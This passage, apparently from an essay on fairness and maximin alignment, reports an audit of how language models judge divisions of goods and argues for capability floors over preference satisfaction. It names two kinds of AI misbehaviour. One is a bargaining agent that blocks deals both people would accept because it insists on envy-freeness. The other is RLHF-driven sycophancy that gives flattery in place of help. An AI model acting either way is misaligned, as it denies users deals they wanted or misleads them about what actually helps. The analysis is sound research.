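Models generally applied stricter standards than people did. They nearly always accepted envy-free divisions, but were much less likely to accept divisions that met only weaker standards, which people accepted about half the time. An envy-free division of indivisible items may not exist, as when two people both want the only diamond. An agent that insisted on one could block a deal that both people would have accepted.

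Every model accepted mutually beneficial swaps more than 80% of the time, while people accepted them less than half the time. Most models never gave up value to benefit someone else, but a substantial fraction of people did. The wording of the question also changed the standard models applied. They tended to check for proportionality or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether to swap. Fine-tuning two models on the human answers mainly taught them to copy the most common answer, or made them less accurate.

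The audit doesn't test whether a model would put the worst off first, because its questions leave out need, merit and earlier disadvantage, and the models judged their own share instead of dividing things between other people. It does show that a developer can't assume a model bargaining for its users will judge fairness as they do.

### Whether satisfied preferences are the right measure

Maximin training for language models usually counts a group as well off if it gets answers it prefers. Capability theorists reject preference satisfaction as a measure, partly because people with few opportunities learn to want less. Language models add another problem because people usually compare answers before acting on them. A tenant facing eviction might prefer a sympathetic answer to a blunt one that says to file a form within seven days, even though only the blunt one helps them keep their home.

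*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF frequently makes models sycophantic. If the worst-served group likes flattery, raising that group's reward could mean giving it more flattery and less help.

The main argument for using preferences is that they let people, rather than experts, judge what is good for them. This argument is strong for tone, length and style, where the user is the best judge and nobody else is much affected. It is weaker for legal or medical advice, where users often ask because they can't judge the answer.

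Using people's preferences also leaves developers with moral judgements to make. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views only moves these judgements elsewhere, often out of sight. In MaxMin-RLHF, developers make them when they choose the number of groups, the annotators and the starting point of each scale. A list of capabilities involves judgements at least as controversial, but people can read the list and object to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), discussed in the paper on sycophancy, also reject matching preferences as the goal. They propose standards that everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate.

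A developer could combine maximin with the capability approach by using maximin to train on preferences, subject to floors on what users must be able to do with the answers. To check the floors, researchers could randomly assign people from different groups to different models and ask them to appeal against a fine or find out whether they qualify for a benefit. Success rates are harder to exaggerate than ratings, and they have a natural zero, at which nobody succeeds. If the group with the lowest success rate wasn't the group with the lowest reward, maximin training on preferences would give priority to the wrong people.
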